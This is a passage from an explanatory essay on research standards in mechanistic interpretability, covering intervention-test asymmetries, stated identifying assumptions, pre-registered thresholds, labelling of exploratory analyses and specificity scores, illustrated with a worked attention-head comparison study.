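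The price results show why this differs from saying that reuse is absent. Restoring the heads brings back 66% of the preference, but removing them takes away only 31%. The model may have a backup for price, or it may normally use another route. The intervals for moved place are also wide because the place transfers well in some age families and hardly at all in others. The model may store the place in different directions in the families where it transfers poorly.

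Eftekharizadeh applies the same asymmetry. Passing the test is necessary to claim a shared mechanism but not sufficient, and failing it shows only that one intervention, at one site and strength, did not produce the evidence. To show that the model has no shared mechanism, researchers would have to rule out every other set of components, position and encoding. But they can bound the effect they tested. In the output-machinery results, the upper limit of 9 for moved place is good evidence that these directions carry little information about places.

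After an open result, the researchers may not adjust the directions and rerun the same test. They can use the 48 families to develop a better candidate, but those families then become selection prompts, and the new candidate must be tested on new families.

### Stating what the study assumes

A study can pass all its numerical tests and still rest on a false assumption. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers must state the assumptions under which an intervention identifies a mechanism. A score measures what changed, but researchers also need a reason to think that the proposed mechanism caused it. For patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: the circuit includes every causal route, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the metric captures the behaviour in question. They take the idea from econometrics, where researchers justify a causal estimate by stating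 its assumptions and defending them.

Lin and Liu looked for statements of identifying assumptions in ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section dedicated to these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Eight used a score such as faithfulness in place of all or part of an argument about assumptions. These counts can't show how common the problem is, because Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and only one person coded them.

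Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. However, they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. One can rarely tell from an abstract whether a paper has such a section, so this result adds little to the first. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of an assumption. Their case rests mainly on their argument, which holds regardless of how many papers already comply.

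For the comparison study, the list would look like this:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 heads include every important route | Other heads also carry places, or take over when these are missing | Necessity is too low, and a pass supports only one mechanism among several |
| Moving a place doesn't open a dormant pathway | The directions mix a signal that later components ignore with one that is normally constant | Moved place no longer supports reuse |
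| The logit difference measures comparison | An edit suppresses one item's name without changing its place | Necessity and moved place are both unreliable |
| Red-tag questions don't use the order | The model finds the tagged item by its place | Specificity is too low |
| All relations number places from the same end | The model ranks ages from youngest to oldest | Moved place may be strongly negative for age although the model reuses the heads |
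| The 12 families represent other wordings | One person wrote them all in a similar style | The intervals are too narrow |

For each core assumption, Lin and Liu ask for a test, an estimate of how the conclusion changes if the assumption fails, or a statement of what would count against it. The researchers can test for a dormant pathway by moving only the part of the signal that later components can read. For the numbering of ages, they can write down in advance that they will run a new test with the order reversed if the score is strongly negative. Otherwise, they might reverse the numbers after seeing the result and count it as a pass.

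### Do strict standards stifle exploration?

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) urge the field to go further and develop shared guidelines. They propose a public platform where researchers post replications and failed results, debate guidelines, and trace each claim to the evidence it depends on. They answer the objection that formal standards would stifle creativity by saying that guidelines should set only minimal requirements and stay open to revision. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

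McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds before analysing a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets. One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of removing components. Within a single model, three of the four tests were certain to pass, because the predictions equal the measurements by construction or by a mathematical identity. The fourth missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74. The tests between separately trained models could fail and did, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69 for component effects. McCann credits these failures with prompting the paper's main idea, that the models encode similar information in rotated coordinates. Setting strict thresholds can therefore help exploration, but a threshold is informative only if a wrong explanation could miss it.

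The objection is strongest when such rules are applied to every study. The comparison study needs 60 prompt families, and a researcher who had to write them before looking inside a model would test few ideas. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies. Researchers also need freedom to change course in early work, because they may not yet know which heads or positions to examine.

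Labelling is an easier remedy. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) marks each analysis as pre-registered, exploratory, a pilot, or one whose interpretation the authors fixed after the main study but before seeing its result. Authors can then report a surprising exploratory result, and readers can give it less weight. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise says that its checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work, and asks authors to match their claims to their methods. Four language models rated up to 186 published claims for that paper, and judged between 34% and 51% to be stronger than the methods supported. The raters agreed only moderately, so these figures are rough.

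Labels and stated assumptions take little effort and don't restrict the search, so there is a good case for requiring them now. Strict rules set in advance are worth the burden when researchers move from suggesting a mechanism to claiming they have confirmed it. The case for using the same thresholds across the field is weaker, because the right threshold depends on the claim.

Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score that divides a candidate's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and control behaviours. In the results that support reuse, removing the heads causes drops of 76 points on height, 73 on age, 70 on price, 64 on invented relations and 8 on red-tag questions about height. If these questions all start with the same logit difference and the red-tag questions are the only control, the score for height is 76/84, or 0.90. If the other three relations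 also count as controls, it falls to 76/291, or 0.26. A general threshold of 0.5 would then reject the heads because the model reuses them across relations.
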